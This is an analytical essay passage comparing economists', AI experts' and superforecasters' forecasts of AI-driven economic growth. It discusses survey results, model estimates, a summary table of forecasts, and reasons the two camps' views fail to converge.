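In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report a survey about the US economy that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The participants were 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 "superforecasters," people with an unusually good record of predicting events, according to a summary of the same title by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the survey.

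The groups largely agreed about how fast AI would progress. Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and AI experts gave 62%. In the moderate scenario, AI can complete coding tasks that take a person five days, and robots can do basic work at home. In the rapid scenario, which economists gave a 14% chance, AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

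The median forecast was nevertheless growth of about 2.5% a year. When economists assumed rapid progress, their median forecast for 2050 rose only to 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1 to 7%. Their reasons included slow adoption, scarce energy and chips, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. Some also cited an aging population, trade wars and falling immigration. Unlike most of the objections considered so far, these would slow the economy even if AI worked as hoped.

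A forecast of 3.5% is hard to reconcile with such capable machines. It implies a US economy in 2050 only 25% larger than in the median forecast that doesn't assume them. At σ = 0.3 and with workers free to move, the formula for partial automation gives a gain of 25% when people keep about 86% of the work. Economists would have to expect firms to leave most of that work to people for 20 years after AI and robots could do it. War, unrest or a shrinking workforce could explain part of the gap, but the forecast still implies extremely slow adoption or weak links that severely limit growth.

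Models give a much wider range. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, mostly over about a decade. Acemoglu estimates 0.07 percentage points, the Penn Wharton Budget Model 0.15, the International Monetary Fund 0.2 for Europe, and Goldman Sachs 1.5. At the high end, growth reaches about 18% a year in a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh if AI automates everything within 20 years, and 30% by 2035 in Epoch AI's GATE model. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

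The low estimates share methods and assumptions, so they are not independent evidence. The IMF and researchers writing for the European Central Bank used Acemoglu's method. The Penn Wharton and IMF calculations also use his assumption that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of the tasks AI can affect. If that number is far too low for newer AI, all these estimates are too low. The high estimates have a similar weakness because they assume that AI will eventually be able to do nearly everything. Erdil, who helped build GATE, does not personally predict that US growth will average 30% over the next ten years.

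People who work in AI tend to give high numbers too. Moll and Imas quote Amodei, who suggests something like 10 to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicts that growth could reach 30% or more within the decade. They also quote Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Elon Musk endorsed. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but two doublings in a decade would need only 15% a year. Amodei's range is also double-digit but well short of explosive growth.

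On an Epoch AI podcast, one speaker said that a forecast of 10% growth by 2035 would look insanely high to economists and insanely low to AI people.

### How much of the dispute is about timing

These forecasts cover different places, periods and thresholds, so some apparent contradictions disappear when they are set side by side.

| Forecast | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | World output per person grows over 30% a year for more than ten years | Starts by 2100 | About 30% |
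| Superforecasters, 2022 | World growth above 15% in one year | By 2100 | 2.5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | World growth above 15% in one year | By 2100 | 25% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | World growth of at least 30% in one year | By 2100, given advanced AI | About 50% |
| Economists, 2025–26 | US growth rate | 2050, given rapid AI progress | 3.5% a year |
| Moll and Imas, 2026 | Growth above 10% in advanced economies | Next 10 to 15 years | "Extremely unlikely" |

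Moll and Imas make no claim about the later part of the century, so they don't contradict Erdil and Besiroglu. Someone could rule out explosive growth through 2041, put its chance at about 1.2% in each later year, and still give it even odds by 2100.

The bets also depend on when explosive growth starts. If a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 were spread evenly over the years from 2027, the chance would be about 6% by the end of 2033 and 14% by the start of 2043. The 2033 bet has a lower threshold, so its fast-growth side is more likely to win than the 6% suggests, but a person with these beliefs should probably still decline the fast-growth side of both bets. That side makes sense only for someone who expects the acceleration to come early.

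Disagreement about when highly capable AI will arrive explains only part of the dispute. In a survey described in *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, leading growth economists predicted about 2% annual growth for the coming century, and most gave a 90% range of 1 to 4%. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of such AI and much less about its timing. This supports Coey's view that the divide comes largely from economists' belief in weak links. It also means that further progress in AI may do little to settle the argument until its effects appear in the economy.

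### Why the two camps do not converge

The 2022 figures in the table come from a forecasting tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the organizers tried to bring the two groups together by having participants read each other's arguments and offering rewards for predicting the other group's forecasts. The median superforecaster's forecast fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25%. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent between 20 and 80 hours studying the other side's arguments, and their forecasts did not converge either.

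The essay's author, a skeptic about explosive growth, thinks the arguments on both sides are too weak to overcome people's starting beliefs. In Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, growth explodes under some assumptions and stays ordinary under others, so readers can choose the assumptions they already found plausible. The author attributes those starting beliefs to a lifetime of evidence that has almost nothing to do with AI.

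Suppose both groups see evidence that is twice as likely if fast growth is coming as if it isn't. A person who started at 2.5% should move to about 5%, and one who started at 25% should move to 40%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they are now further apart in percentage points. To reach 50%, the first person would need evidence 39 times as likely if fast growth is coming as if it isn't, and the second would need evidence three times as likely.

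Moll and Imas explain high forecasts less charitably. They suggest that people who work in AI may extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy, reason toward the conclusion they want, or find the mathematics of growth theory seductive. Caplan similarly accuses Barnett of exaggerating the importance of whatever he is thinking about. Such biases are plausible, especially where people have money or careers at stake. But economists have long studied steady growth of about 2%, which could make them too slow to expect a change.
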